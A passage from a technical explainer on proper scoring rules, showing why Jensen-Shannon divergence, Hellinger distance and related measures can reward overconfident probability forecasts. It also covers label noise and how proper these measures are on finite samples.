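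| Spherical | length of the true arrow × (1 − cosine of the angle between the arrows) | 0.0127 | 0.0121 |

Only the Brier divergence stays the same when the forecast and the truth are swapped. If a score is proper but not strictly proper, its divergence is 0 for some wrong forecasts. For example, when the true probability is 70%, the zero-one score gives a divergence of 0 for a 60% forecast and 0.4 for a 40% forecast.

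### The direction of Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL is not symmetric, and only one of its two directions is a score divergence. That direction is KL(q‖p), the sum of qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ), which averages over the true distribution q. Lad and Sanfilippo interpret KL as an expected margin of victory. Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes q expects a margin of KL(q‖p) over a rival who announces p. The rival, who believes p, expects to win by KL(p‖q). Both margins are positive, so each expects to beat the other. If the outcomes follow q, the long-run average margin is KL(q‖p).

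The difference between the two directions of KL divergence is clearest with a single outcome. Suppose the forecast p gives rain a 60% chance and it rains. The observed distribution q puts probability 1 on rain, so KL(q‖p) is 1 × ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, which is the ordinary logarithmic score. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), is infinite because it includes the term 0.4 × ln(0.4/0) for dry weather. It is infinite against any single outcome unless the forecast gave that outcome probability 1. With more observations, it becomes finite only once every outcome with a nonzero forecast probability has occurred at least once.

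The two directions can also rank two forecasts differently when the truth is known exactly. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and two forecasters have the right mean but the wrong spread.

| Forecast standard deviation | KL(q‖p), truth first | KL(p‖q), forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree (overconfident) | 2.90 | 0.65 |
| 6 degrees (underconfident) | 0.32 | 0.81 |

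When the true distribution is the divergence's first argument, the overconfident forecast is about nine times worse, because many temperatures fall where it gave almost no probability. Reversing the order makes the overconfident forecast do better, because the average then covers only temperatures to which the forecast gave probability.

Published formulas for the divergence of the logarithmic score differ in direction. Gneiting and Raftery give the sum of qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ), where p is the forecast and q the truth. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give the sum of fⱼ ln(fⱼ/gⱼ), where f is the forecast, but their own definition of a score divergence yields the sum of gⱼ ln(gⱼ/fⱼ). Their divergence for the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is equivalent to KL between normal distributions, also puts the truth first, so the formula with f first is probably a slip. Anyone using a software function for KL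 can check its direction by comparing a 60% forecast with a single rainy day, which should give 0.51.

### Two tests for a divergence

The first test of whether a proper score produces a given divergence uses the form of the expected score. S(p, q) is the sum of qⱼ · S(p, j), so it is linear in q. The rest of the score divergence, −H(q), contains only q. The test is therefore to expand the divergence, drop every term that contains q alone, and check whether the remainder is linear in q. A term that contains p alone is allowed, since it adds the same amount to the score for every outcome. If the remainder is linear, the coefficient of qᵢ is the score for outcome i. That score must be proper, because a divergence is never negative and is zero when p = q.

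The Brier divergence expands to

(sum of pⱼ²) − 2(sum of pⱼqⱼ) + (sum of qⱼ²).

Dropping the last term leaves an expression that is linear in q. The score it gives for outcome i is (sum of pⱼ²) − 2pᵢ, which is the Brier score minus 1.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) is the average KL divergence of p and q from their equal mixture, (p + q)/2. With H as Shannon's entropy, it can be rearranged as

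JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

Dropping the last term, −½H(q), from the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) leaves H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p). Shannon entropy is nonlinear, and the first term applies it to a mixture of p and q, so the remainder is not linear in q and no proper score has JSD as its divergence.

For any score divergence, the gap between two forecasts' divergences equals the gap between their expected scores, so it is linear in q, the true chance of rain. When rain is impossible, forecasts of 50% and 90% have JSDs of 0.216 and 0.526, and subtracting the second from the first gives a gap of −0.310. When rain is certain, the JSDs are 0.216 and 0.036, a gap of 0.180. If the gap were linear, it would be halfway between these values, at −0.065, when the true chance is 50%. It is −0.102, so JSD is not a score divergence.

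Leonard Savage's 1971 paper supplies a second test, which applies only to symmetric divergences. Gneiting and Raftery cite it as a necessary condition: for a yes/no event, a symmetric score divergence must be proportional to (p − q)². The reason is short, at least for smooth entropy curves. The score divergence of a yes/no event is H(p) + H′(p)(q − p) − H(q). If swapping p and q makes no difference, then

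H(p) − H(q) = ½(H′(p) + H′(q)) × (p − q).

The change in H between any two points must equal the average of its slopes at those points times the distance between them. Only straight lines and parabolas have this property, and a parabola with second derivative −2c gives the divergence c(p − q)².

JSD also fails this test. Doubling the distance between forecasts should multiply the divergence by four, but JSD rises from 0.216 between 0% and 50% to 0.693 between 0% and 100%, a factor of 3.2. Total variation, which is |p − q| for a yes/no event, only doubles. Lad and Sanfilippo discuss Kullback's symmetric distance, which adds the two directions of KL together. It fails because it is infinite between 0% and 100%.

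A distance that is not the divergence of a proper score could still be useful if some proper score ranked forecasts in the same order. For a yes/no event with a known true chance, |p − q| and the Brier score rank forecasts in the same order. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1985 result by Robert Nau which implies that, for probability densities, no proper score ranks forecasts in the same order as total variation or the Hellinger distance.

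### Why KL is the only f-divergence with a proper score

Total variation, JSD and squared Hellinger distance all belong to a family called *f-divergences*. An f-divergence has the form

sum of qⱼ · f(pⱼ/qⱼ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It compares the distributions only through the ratios of their probabilities. Choosing f(t) = −ln t gives KL(q‖p), the direction that belongs to the logarithmic score.

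Waghmare and Ziegel state that KL is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper score, and credit the result to Imre Csiszár's 1991 work. Csiszár's proof needed at least five possible outcomes and later proofs needed three, so it was less clear whether the result covers yes/no events. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, proved that for two or more outcomes, only KL and its positive multiples are both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence. Their proof sets the two formulas equal for a yes/no event and compares slopes. After subtracting the slope of f at 1, the slope at xⁿ must be n times the slope at x. Among increasing functions, only logarithms satisfy this condition, and a logarithmic slope gives KL.

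The two-outcome case deserved a separate proof because related results fail there. Suppose a forecaster splits rain into morning rain and afternoon rain but has no information about the time of day. The forecast is 30%, 30% and 40% for morning rain, afternoon rain and dry weather, and the true chances are 35%, 35% and 30%. Merging the two kinds of rain discards no information that helps distinguish the forecast from the truth. KL stays at 0.0216 after merging, but the Brier divergence rises from 0.015 to 0.02, so it depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, KL is the only Bregman divergence that such merging never changes. With only two outcomes there is nothing to merge, so any score that treats "yes" and "no" alike has a divergence that meets this condition.

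A forecaster who wants a measure that is based on ratios of probabilities and also gives a proper score can therefore use only KL. Jiao and colleagues' example of squared total variation shows how narrow the overlap between f-divergences and score divergences is. With two outcomes, it equals a multiple of (p − q)², so it is a score divergence, but squaring total variation takes it out of the f-divergence family.

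### Kernel scores and symmetry

JSD is symmetric and improper, which might suggest that symmetry causes the problem. But the divergences of the Brier score and the CRPS are symmetric as well. Both are *kernel scores*, a family that starts from a symmetric function h(x, x′) expressing how different two outcomes are. With X and X′ as independent draws from the forecast, the score is

S(p, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′).

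This is the earlier formula for the CRPS with h in place of the distance |x − x′|. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) notes that if h is 0 for identical outcomes and 1 for different ones, the result is half the several-outcome Brier score. For outcomes with several coordinates, such as tomorrow's temperature in five cities, setting h to the distance between points gives the *energy score*.

Not every h gives a proper score. The score divergence of a kernel score is

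−½ × (sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) · h(i, j) over all pairs of outcomes),

so h must never make this negative. A function that meets the requirement is *conditionally negative definite*. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a kernel score to be proper.

Raising the distance to different powers shows where the boundary lies. Suppose the outcome is certain to be 0, so the correct forecast scores 0. Compare it with a forecast that gives −1 and 1 a probability of one half each. This wrong forecast is always at distance 1 from the outcome, and two draws from it are 2 apart half the time.

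| h(x, x′) | Score of the wrong forecast |
|---|---|
| distance | 1 − ½ × ½ × 2 = 0.5 |
| distance squared | 1 − ½ × ½ × 4 = 0 |
| distance cubed | 1 − ½ × ½ × 8 = −1 |

The plain distance penalises the wrong forecast. The squared distance reduces to the squared error of the forecast's mean, which is proper but, as the first section explained, not strictly proper. The cubed distance gives the wrong forecast a better score than the correct one, so it is improper.

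Kernel scores also have a geometric interpretation. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a kernel score assigns each outcome a point in some space, possibly infinite-dimensional, so that h is the squared distance between points. The score divergence between two distributions is then the squared distance between their average positions. For a yes/no event, the points are 0 and 1 on a line, the average position of a forecast p is p itself, and the divergence is (p − q)². Statisticians use the same distance, under the name *maximum mean discrepancy*, to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

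A squared distance between two points is symmetric, so every kernel score has a symmetric divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel also prove the converse under three conditions:

- The score is *regular*, meaning that honest forecasts have finite expected scores and no forecast has an expected score of minus infinity.
- The forecasts under consideration include those that put all their probability on a single outcome.
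- The tangents to the entropy change continuously as the forecast changes, in a technical sense called weak continuity.

Under these conditions, a proper score has a symmetric divergence if and only if it is a kernel score, apart from an added term that depends only on the outcome. For a yes/no event, this result becomes Savage's test, and h is a single number, the difference between "yes" and "no".

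The second condition rules out some scores with symmetric divergences. The quadratic score for densities is strictly proper and has the symmetric divergence ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx, where f and g are the forecast and true densities, but Waghmare and Ziegel show that it is not a kernel score. It applies only to forecasts with a density, so it cannot evaluate a forecast that puts all its probability on 15 degrees.

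Symmetry is thus compatible with propriety, and under the theorem's conditions a kernel score provides it. The square root of a strictly proper kernel score's divergence is also a *metric*, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. But this property doesn't guarantee that a divergence comes from a proper score. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) restates the known result that the square root of JSD is a metric, yet JSD does not come from a proper score because the entropy of the mixture is not linear in q.

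### The proper score behind Jensen-Shannon divergence

JSD does have a connection to proper scoring, but the score in question grades a different forecast. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws an outcome from p if it lands heads and from q if it lands tails, and shows only the outcome to a classifier. The classifier must state the probability that the outcome came from p, and the logarithmic score grades its answer. The score is strictly proper, so the best answer is the correct probability. For an outcome with probability pⱼ under one distribution and qⱼ under the other, this is pⱼ/(pⱼ + qⱼ). The expected score of the best classifier, its lowest possible *log loss*, is

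−½(sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/(pⱼ + qⱼ))) − ½(sum of qⱼ ln(qⱼ/(pⱼ + qⱼ))) = ln 2 − JSD(p, q).

The ln 2 appears because pⱼ + qⱼ is twice the mixture's probability. If p and q are identical, the classifier's best forecast is always 50%, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, and JSD is zero. If the two distributions have no outcomes in common, the classifier always assigns probability 1 to the correct distribution, so its loss is zero and JSD reaches its maximum of ln 2.

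For example, let p give rain a 50% chance and q give it 90%. If it rains, the best classifier assigns a probability of 0.5/1.4 = 36% to the outcome having come from p. If it stays dry, that probability is 0.5/0.6 = 83%. The classifier's expected log loss is 0.591, which is lower than ln 2 by 0.102, the JSD between the two distributions.

JSD entered machine learning this way through the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one neural network generates artificial samples, such as images, and a second learns to distinguish them from real data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs, connected the second network's best result to JSD. *KGAN* (2017) derives the formula above for the average loss. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) writes the best result as 2·JSD − 2 ln 2, because the original method adds the results for real and artificial samples instead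 of averaging them, and treats higher values as better.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that this link holds for every f-divergence, not only JSD. For a suitable choice of loss, the divergence equals the amount by which seeing the outcome lowers the best achievable loss in a two-class problem like this one. If the loss is the classifier's error rate in guessing which distribution the outcome came from, the divergence is half the total variation. In the rain example, seeing the outcome lowers the best error rate from 50% to 30%.

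The classifier also explains why JSD fails the first test. If its answers for rain and dry weather were fixed in advance, its expected loss would be linear in q, as an expected score has to be. But its best answers change with q, so its lowest expected loss is the minimum of many straight lines, which is a curve. The logarithmic score gives the classifier a reason to be honest about where an outcome came from, but gives the forecaster, who chooses p, no such reason. The forecaster gets the lowest JSD from the forecast that is hardest to tell apart from the observed frequencies, and with a limited record that can be an overconfident one ("Why can Jensen-Shannon divergence reward overconfident forecasts?").

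## Why can Jensen-Shannon divergence reward overconfident forecasts?

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and a judge will compare the forecast with the next day's weather using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The forecaster gets the lowest expected divergence by announcing about 82%, and any announcement between 70% and about 91% does better than an honest 70%. JSD works well for comparing two known distributions, but it can reward overconfidence when one of them is a short record of outcomes. The problem is largest when the record is a single outcome.

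### Definition and appeal

JSD is the average KL divergence of two distributions p and q from their equal mixture, m = (p + q)/2. The usual reference is a 1991 paper by Jianhua Lin. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) lists its advantages over KL: JSD is symmetric and bounded, and it stays finite when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows. These properties come from the mixture m, which gives every outcome at least half the probability that p or q gives it. The ratios inside the logarithms therefore never exceed 2, and neither KL term can exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. By contrast, KL(q‖p) is infinite if the forecast p gives zero probability to something that can happen.

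Many uses of JSD don't involve outcomes. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked language models how likely a traveler was to choose each of 300 US airports. The JSD between the answers of different-sized Llama models was 0.36 to 0.50, compared with only 0.13 to 0.33 between one model's answers to different prompts. Propriety doesn't matter here because the comparison doesn't score a forecast, and a symmetric measure suits the task because neither model's answers are the truth.

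### JSD against one outcome

Suppose the forecast gave probability p to what happened. The observed distribution puts probability 1 on that outcome, so the mixture gives it (1 + p)/2. Every other outcome gets half its forecast probability. The KL divergence of the observed distribution from the mixture is

ln(2/(1 + p)),

and that of the forecast from the mixture is

p ln(2p/(1 + p)) + (1 − p) ln 2.

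Half the sum of the two is

L(p) = ln 2 + ½[p ln p − (1 + p) ln(1 + p)].

This penalty is 0 if the forecast gave the outcome 100%, 0.216 if it gave it 50%, and 0.693 if it gave it 0%.

If the event has probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected penalty is q · L(p) + (1 − q) · L(1 − p). The slope of L at p is −½ ln((1 + p)/p), so the expected penalty stops falling where

q ln((1 + p)/p) = (1 − q) ln((2 − p)/(1 − p)).

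L always curves upwards, so this equation has one solution, and the solution is the best report. Solving it numerically gives the following.

| True chance | Best report | Expected JSD, honest report | Expected JSD, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 0.2081 | 0.2067 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.1847 | 0.1791 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.1445 | 0.1326 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.0849 | 0.0692 |

When the true probability is below one half, the best report is too low instead of too high, so for a true 30% it is about 18%. The best report equals the true probability only at 0%, 50% and 100%. The exaggeration becomes extreme near 0% and 100%. If the odds in favor of the event are n to 1, the best report gives it roughly a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of not happening. For a true 95%, where the odds are 19 to 1, that is about 1 in 524,000.

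Proper scores rank the two reports for a 70% chance the other way round.

| Measure | Honest 70% | Announced 81.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected JSD | 0.1847 | 0.1791 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.210 | 0.224 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 0.611 | 0.651 |

The false report's advantage is small on any one day but grows with the number of forecasts. If the days are independent and the true chance is 70% on each, the expected gap between the two forecasters' totals reaches twice its standard error after about 575 days. A judge with a couple of years of daily forecasts would therefore probably rank the overconfident forecaster first, and a longer series would make this wrong ranking more likely.

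### Why the misses cost too little

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% but reports 71%. Under the logarithmic score, the change lowers the penalty by about 0.014 if it rains and raises it by about 0.033 if it stays dry. Weighted by the 70% and 30% chances, the decrease and the increase are both 0.010, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. Under JSD, the same change lowers the penalty by 0.0044 if it rains and raises it by 0.0073 if it stays dry. The weighted decrease is 0.0031 and the weighted increase is only 0.0022, so the forecaster expects a better score from reporting 71%.

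If an event has a 70% chance, a proper score's penalty when the event doesn't happen must rise 7/3, or about 2.33, times as fast at a forecast of 70% as its penalty when the event happens falls. The Brier and logarithmic scores both have this ratio, but the ratio for Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is only 1.65, so forecasting somewhat above 70% lowers the expected penalty. At 90%, the required ratio is 9, and JSD's is only 3.2.

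The general condition comes from a 1972 theorem by Fischer, which Jiao and colleagues restate. It applies to penalties that depend only on the probability x given to what happened, and it uses the product of x and the penalty's steepness at x. For a yes/no event, the score is proper only if this product is the same at x as at 1 − x. The product is 1 everywhere for the logarithmic score and 2x(1 − x) for the Brier score, and both are symmetric about one half. For JSD it is ½x ln(1 + 1/x), which rises steadily from 0 to 0.347. The product is therefore always larger for the more likely outcome, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by giving that outcome a higher probability than they believe it has.

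Jensen-Shannon divergence can reward overconfident forecasts because its penalty for a miss rises too slowly as the forecast nears certainty. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.686 for a forecast of 99.8% and 0.526 for an honest forecast of 90%. That extra 0.160 applies one time in ten on average, which isn't enough to cancel the 0.035 reduction in penalty the other nine times. Under the logarithmic score, the extra penalty for the miss would be 3.9. The divergence's upper limit of ln 2 contributes to the problem, but a bounded score can still be strictly proper, as the Brier score is for a yes/no event, where it never exceeds 1.

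Fischer also showed that with three or more outcomes, the only proper scores that depend solely on the probability given to what happened are the logarithmic score and its rescaled versions. L(p) depends only on that probability but isn't logarithmic, so JSD against one outcome can't be proper there either. If the true chances of dry weather, rain and snow are 50%, 30% and 20%, the forecast with the best expected score under JSD is about 64%, 26% and 10%.

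### Hellinger distance and total variation

Other popular divergences have the same fault in different degrees. The squared Hellinger distance is half the sum of (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)² over all outcomes. Against a single outcome it reduces to 1 − √p, where p is again the probability given to what happened. The expected value for a yes/no event is

1 − q√p − (1 − q)√(1 − p),

and it is lowest at

p = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

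The best report squares the odds, so a forecaster who believes the odds are 9 to 1 should announce 81 to 1. For true chances of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the best reports are 69%, 84%, 94% and 98.8%. These exaggerate more than JSD's best reports in the middle of the scale and less near certainty.

Total variation is half the sum of |pⱼ − qⱼ|. Against a single outcome it equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the forecast gave that outcome. For a yes/no event this is the absolute error, so the best report is certainty in the likelier answer, as in the first section's rain example. If the true chance is exactly 50%, every report does equally well. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that 1 − p is also the error rate of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to its stated probabilities. Such a classifier makes the fewest errors if it always picks the likelier answer,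 which requires giving that answer a probability of 1.

If the best report is known, a judge can undo the distortion by replacing each forecast with the report that would have been best for someone who believed it, and then computing the divergence. The forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, because the judge has already done so on their behalf. Applied to the squared Hellinger distance, this correction turns 1 − √p into

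1 − p / √(p² + (1 − p)²),

which is the spherical score plus 1. Applied to total variation, it gives the zero-one score. JSD has no such tidy result, but the corrected score is still strictly proper for a yes/no event. An announced 70%, for example, would score 0.068 if the event happened and 0.438 if it did not. These corrected scores are no longer divergences between the stated forecast and the outcome, so anyone willing to go this far could just as well pick a standard proper score.

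### The square root is worse

The square root of JSD, called the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, is popular because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This property also makes it unsuitable for scoring a yes/no forecast against its outcome.

Let D be the distance between "certain rain" and "certain dry". By the triangle inequality, any forecast's distance from "rain" plus its distance from "dry" is at least D. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the expected distance is half that sum, so it is at least D/2. Forecasting certain rain gives an expected distance of D/2, because the distance is 0 if it rains and D if it doesn't. If rain is more likely, the distance from "rain" gets more weight, and a similar argument shows that no forecast has a smaller expected distance than certain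 rain. The proof works for every symmetric measure that obeys the triangle inequality, including total variation and the unsquared Hellinger distance.

The Jensen-Shannon distance, where lower is better, is √(ln 2), or 0.833, for a certain forecast that turns out wrong and 0 for one that turns out right. For a fair coin, a forecast of 50% always gets a distance of 0.465, while a forecast of certain heads gets 0.416 on average. The honest forecast of 50% has the worst expected distance of any forecast. If the true chance of heads is 70%, the expected distance is 0.415 for a forecast of 70% and 0.250 for a forecast of certain heads.

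The climate scientist Tim Palmer proposed the unsquared Hellinger distance for comparing climate models with data. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues object that it is improper, and they show that when the true chance is 25%, a forecast of 10% scores better than a forecast of 25%. By their formula for a single outcome, the expected distance is 0.451 for a forecast of 25%, 0.377 for 10% and 0.250 for 0%, so a forecast of 0% scores best.

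Software doesn't always make clear whether it returns the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root. The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the square root. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for the Python information theory package dit, describes a function that returns the divergence. ELKI, a data-mining toolkit written in Java, has a separate function for each. A user of the R package philentropy reported on GitHub that its Jensen-Shannon "distance" was really the divergence, and that SciPy gave the square root of the same number. Users can quickly check which one a function returns by comparing a certain outcome, (1, 0), with a 50% forecast, (0.5, 0.5).

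| Quantity returned | Natural logarithms | Base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.216 | 0.311 |
| Distance (square root) | 0.465 | 0.558 |

Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every divergence by the same constant, so the best report stays the same. The base does matter when JSD is added to another quantity. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) trains classifiers on the logarithmic score in natural logarithms plus a base-2 JSD penalty that discourages different predictions for similar inputs. If the penalty also used natural logarithms, it would need a weight 1.44 times as large to have the same effect.

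Taking the square root of the JSD changes which forecast has the best expected score. SciPy's function returns this square root, so one must square each result before averaging to get the expected JSD. Squaring the average of the square roots instead still favors certainty.

Neither version causes this problem if the target is close to the true probabilities. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to match the frequencies of each class among similar cases, with closer cases counting for more. On a standard set of small photographs, this method reduced the largest local calibration error by about 64%. The target averages over neighboring cases, so it is much less extreme than a single label. How many outcomes such a target needs depends on the divergence ("When is it safe to compare forecasts with observed frequencies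 by a divergence?").

### Do bounded measures resist outliers?

The main defense of JSD and its relatives is that a few bad records can't dominate the result. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.1% for an event recorded as having happened receives a penalty of 6.9, about the same as ten forecasts of 50% combined. If the record is wrong, a good forecast receives that penalty. Under JSD, the penalty for a single forecast is at most 0.693.

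The argument is most common in machine learning, where training labels are often wrong. Absolute error has an exact guarantee for yes/no labels. Its penalties for the two possible labels always add up to 1, so flipping each label with probability η changes the expected penalty from R to (1 − 2η)R + η. As long as η is below one half, the same forecast is best with or without the flips. For JSD, the sum of the two penalties ranges from 0.432 for a 50% forecast to 0.693 for a certain one, so its guarantee is only approximate.

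Englesson and Azizpour propose JSD as a compromise between the logarithmic score and absolute error, because networks trained on absolute error learn slowly and often fit even the correct labels poorly. They give the label and the forecast adjustable weights in the mixture. As the label's weight goes to 0, the rescaled loss approaches the logarithmic score, and as it goes to 1, the loss approaches 1 − p. Equal weights give the ordinary JSD. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, a network trained on the logarithmic score classified 95.8% of test images correctly when the training labels were clean, and 87.7% when 40% of the labels were randomly corrupted. With the same corruption, a network trained on a different bounded loss, also between the logarithmic score and absolute error, classified 92.8% correctly. Englesson and Azizpour report state-of-the-art accuracy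 for an extended JSD loss that also rewards consistent predictions for altered copies of an image.

These experiments measure how often the top guess is right, but not whether the probabilities are accurate. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that a loss that is robust in this sense is never strictly proper. A robust loss must have the same best forecast for clean and noisy labels, but the only best forecast under a strictly proper loss is the true probability of the labels used in training, which noise can change. Suppose rain has a 70% chance and 20% of the records are flipped at random. Rain is then recorded 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. Training on the logarithmic score leads to a forecast of 62% instead of 70%, and training on absolute error leads to 100% with or without the flipped records.

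JSD does surprisingly well in this example. Its best report for a 62% frequency is 69.5%, close to the true 70%, because its overconfidence nearly cancels the effect of the flips. At the same noise level, its best reports for true chances of 60%, 80% and 90% are 60%, 79% and 87%. But this only works when the noise is near 20%. For a true 70%, JSD's best report is 82% with clean labels and 57% with 40% of them flipped, and the analyst can't tell from JSD which case applies.

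Olmin and Lindsten also question whether robust losses improve accuracy. Random flips of this kind pull every probability towards an even split but leave the most likely class unchanged, so with unlimited data a strictly proper loss still picks the same classes. With limited data, networks can memorize wrong labels under either kind of loss. Olmin and Lindsten trained small networks to read handwritten digits with up to half the labels corrupted, and those trained on absolute error from a random start seemed to resist the corruption. But absolute-error networks that started from the weights of a network trained on the logarithmic score memorized the wrong labels too, and reached a lower training loss than those with a random start. They conclude that the randomly started networks had got stuck before reaching the best fit, and that the theory of robust losses doesn't explain the resistance.

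If the flip rate η is known, one can account for the noise by converting the forecast p into the chance that the *record* will show rain, (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), and applying the logarithmic score to that. The best report is then the true chance of rain, and for η = 20% the penalty can't exceed −ln 0.2, or 1.61. However, Olmin and Lindsten point out that analysts seldom know the true noise rate. If the only worry is that a few extreme forecasts will dominate an average, the Brier and spherical scores are strictly proper and have bounded penalties. For numerical outcomes, Waghmare and Ziegel describe bounded kernel scores in which the measured difference between two outcomes levels off as they move further apart.

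## When is it safe to compare forecasts with observed frequencies by a divergence?

If the record is a single day, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the best expected Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) by announcing about 82%. With a two-day record the best report falls to 76%, and with ten days to 71%. JSD therefore becomes safer as the number of observations grows, while some other divergences are safe with any number.

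### Propriety for a sample of k outcomes

A divergence judges a forecast against a series of events and not a single one, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) point out in *Verification*. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues therefore define its propriety in terms of the length of the series, k. Suppose k outcomes come from the true distribution q, and call their observed frequencies q̂. The divergence d is *k-proper* if

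E d(q, q̂) ≤ E d(p, q̂) for every p and q,

where E averages over all the samples of k outcomes that q could produce. It is *asymptotically proper* if the inequality holds in the limit as k grows.

Every score divergence is k-proper for every k, and the proof is short. A score divergence equals S(p, q̂) − H(q̂). The first term is the forecast's mean score over the k outcomes, and its expected value is S(p, q) whatever k is. The second term doesn't contain p. Therefore

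E d(p, q̂) = S(p, q) − E H(q̂),

which is lowest at p = q because S is proper. The proof needs each outcome to have the distribution q but doesn't need the outcomes to be independent, so it also covers consecutive days of related weather.

For the Brier score of a yes/no event, the expected divergence works out, with independent outcomes, at

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/k.

The second term is sampling noise. A correct 60% forecast has an expected divergence of 0.024 from the frequency observed over ten days, although its divergence from the true probability is zero. The noise is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't change their expected ranking. With at least two observations, an analyst can estimate the noise as q̂(1 − q̂)/(k − 1) and subtract it to get an unbiased estimate of (p − q)².

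Asymptotic propriety is much easier to satisfy. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that it holds if the divergence between q and the observed frequencies of k outcomes drawn from q stays bounded and goes to zero as k grows. The honest forecast's expected divergence then also goes to zero, the lowest possible value. JSD, total variation and the Hellinger distance all meet this condition when the list of outcomes is finite. But the result doesn't show how large k must be, and in climate work the number of years or locations is usually fixed, so Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise ranking models by a k-proper divergence.

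### Divergences that fail on small samples

Scott Ferson and colleagues proposed the *area validation metric* for checking engineering simulations against measurements. It is the area between two cumulative distribution functions, ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the record contains one observation. The true distribution has an expected area of 1/3 from that observation. A forecast that puts all its probability on 0.5 scores better, with an expected area of 1/4. In simulations by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, forecasts consisting of k evenly spaced point masses scored better than the true distribution for every k up to 25.

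This fault comes from taking the absolute value of the gap between forecast and observed frequencies. At each threshold x, the honest forecast gives the true chance that an outcome is at most x, which is the *mean* of the fraction that will be observed. The expected absolute gap is smallest at the *median* of that fraction, and with k observations the median is almost always a multiple of 1/k. Only a forecast that rises in steps can match these medians, so the fault persists at every finite k, though it shrinks as k grows. Squaring the gap removes the fault, because the mean minimizes expected squared error. With one observation, the expected value of ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx is 1/6 for the true distribution and 1/4 for the forecast of 0.5.

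The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. In the same example, the true distribution has an expected distance of 3/4 from a single observation, while a forecast that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1 always has a distance of 1/2, so the wrong forecast scores better. Similar failures occurred in the simulations for k up to 5.

On a single outcome, a forecast of 10% has a lower expected Hellinger distance than the true 25%, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues report the same for records of k = 2, 5, 6 and 10 days. Summing over all possible records confirms this at k = 2 (0.301 against 0.319). At k = 5, however, the true forecast has the lower expected distance (0.163 against 0.204), as it does at k = 6 and 10. The Hellinger distance is still improper at k = 5, because a forecast of 20% has an even lower expected distance of 0.152.

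An improper divergence can also reward underconfidence. For example, if the divergence is the squared difference between the forecast mean and the observed mean, divided by the forecast's variance, forecasters can lower their expected penalty as far as they like by claiming to be very uncertain. Dividing by a variance that doesn't depend on the forecast makes the divergence k-proper.

Comparing forecasts with observed frequencies by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) rewards overconfidence, as does comparing them with a single outcome. For a yes/no event, the forecast with the lowest expected JSD moves towards the true probability as the number of observations grows.

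| Outcomes in the record (k) | Best report if the true chance is 70% | Best report if the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 74.0% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| 30 | 70.3% | 90.7% |

Beyond the first few rows, the best report is close to q + (2q − 1)/(4k). With c possible answers instead of two, the best report for an answer with true share q is about q + (cq − 1)/(4k), provided each answer appears several times in a typical sample. The number of observations therefore has to be large relative to the number of possible answers. With ten answers and 25 people, the best report for an answer with a true share of 40% is about 43%.

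Even small shifts like these can reverse a ranking of imperfect forecasts. Suppose the true chance is 70%, one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%. Measured against the true chance, the cautious 60% forecast has a slightly lower JSD, 0.0055 against 0.0067. Measured against the observed frequencies in samples of three outcomes, the overconfident 80% forecast has the lower expected JSD, 0.064 against 0.072. The 60% forecast has the lower expected JSD again only when samples reach about 20 outcomes.

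### Wasserstein and Cramér distances

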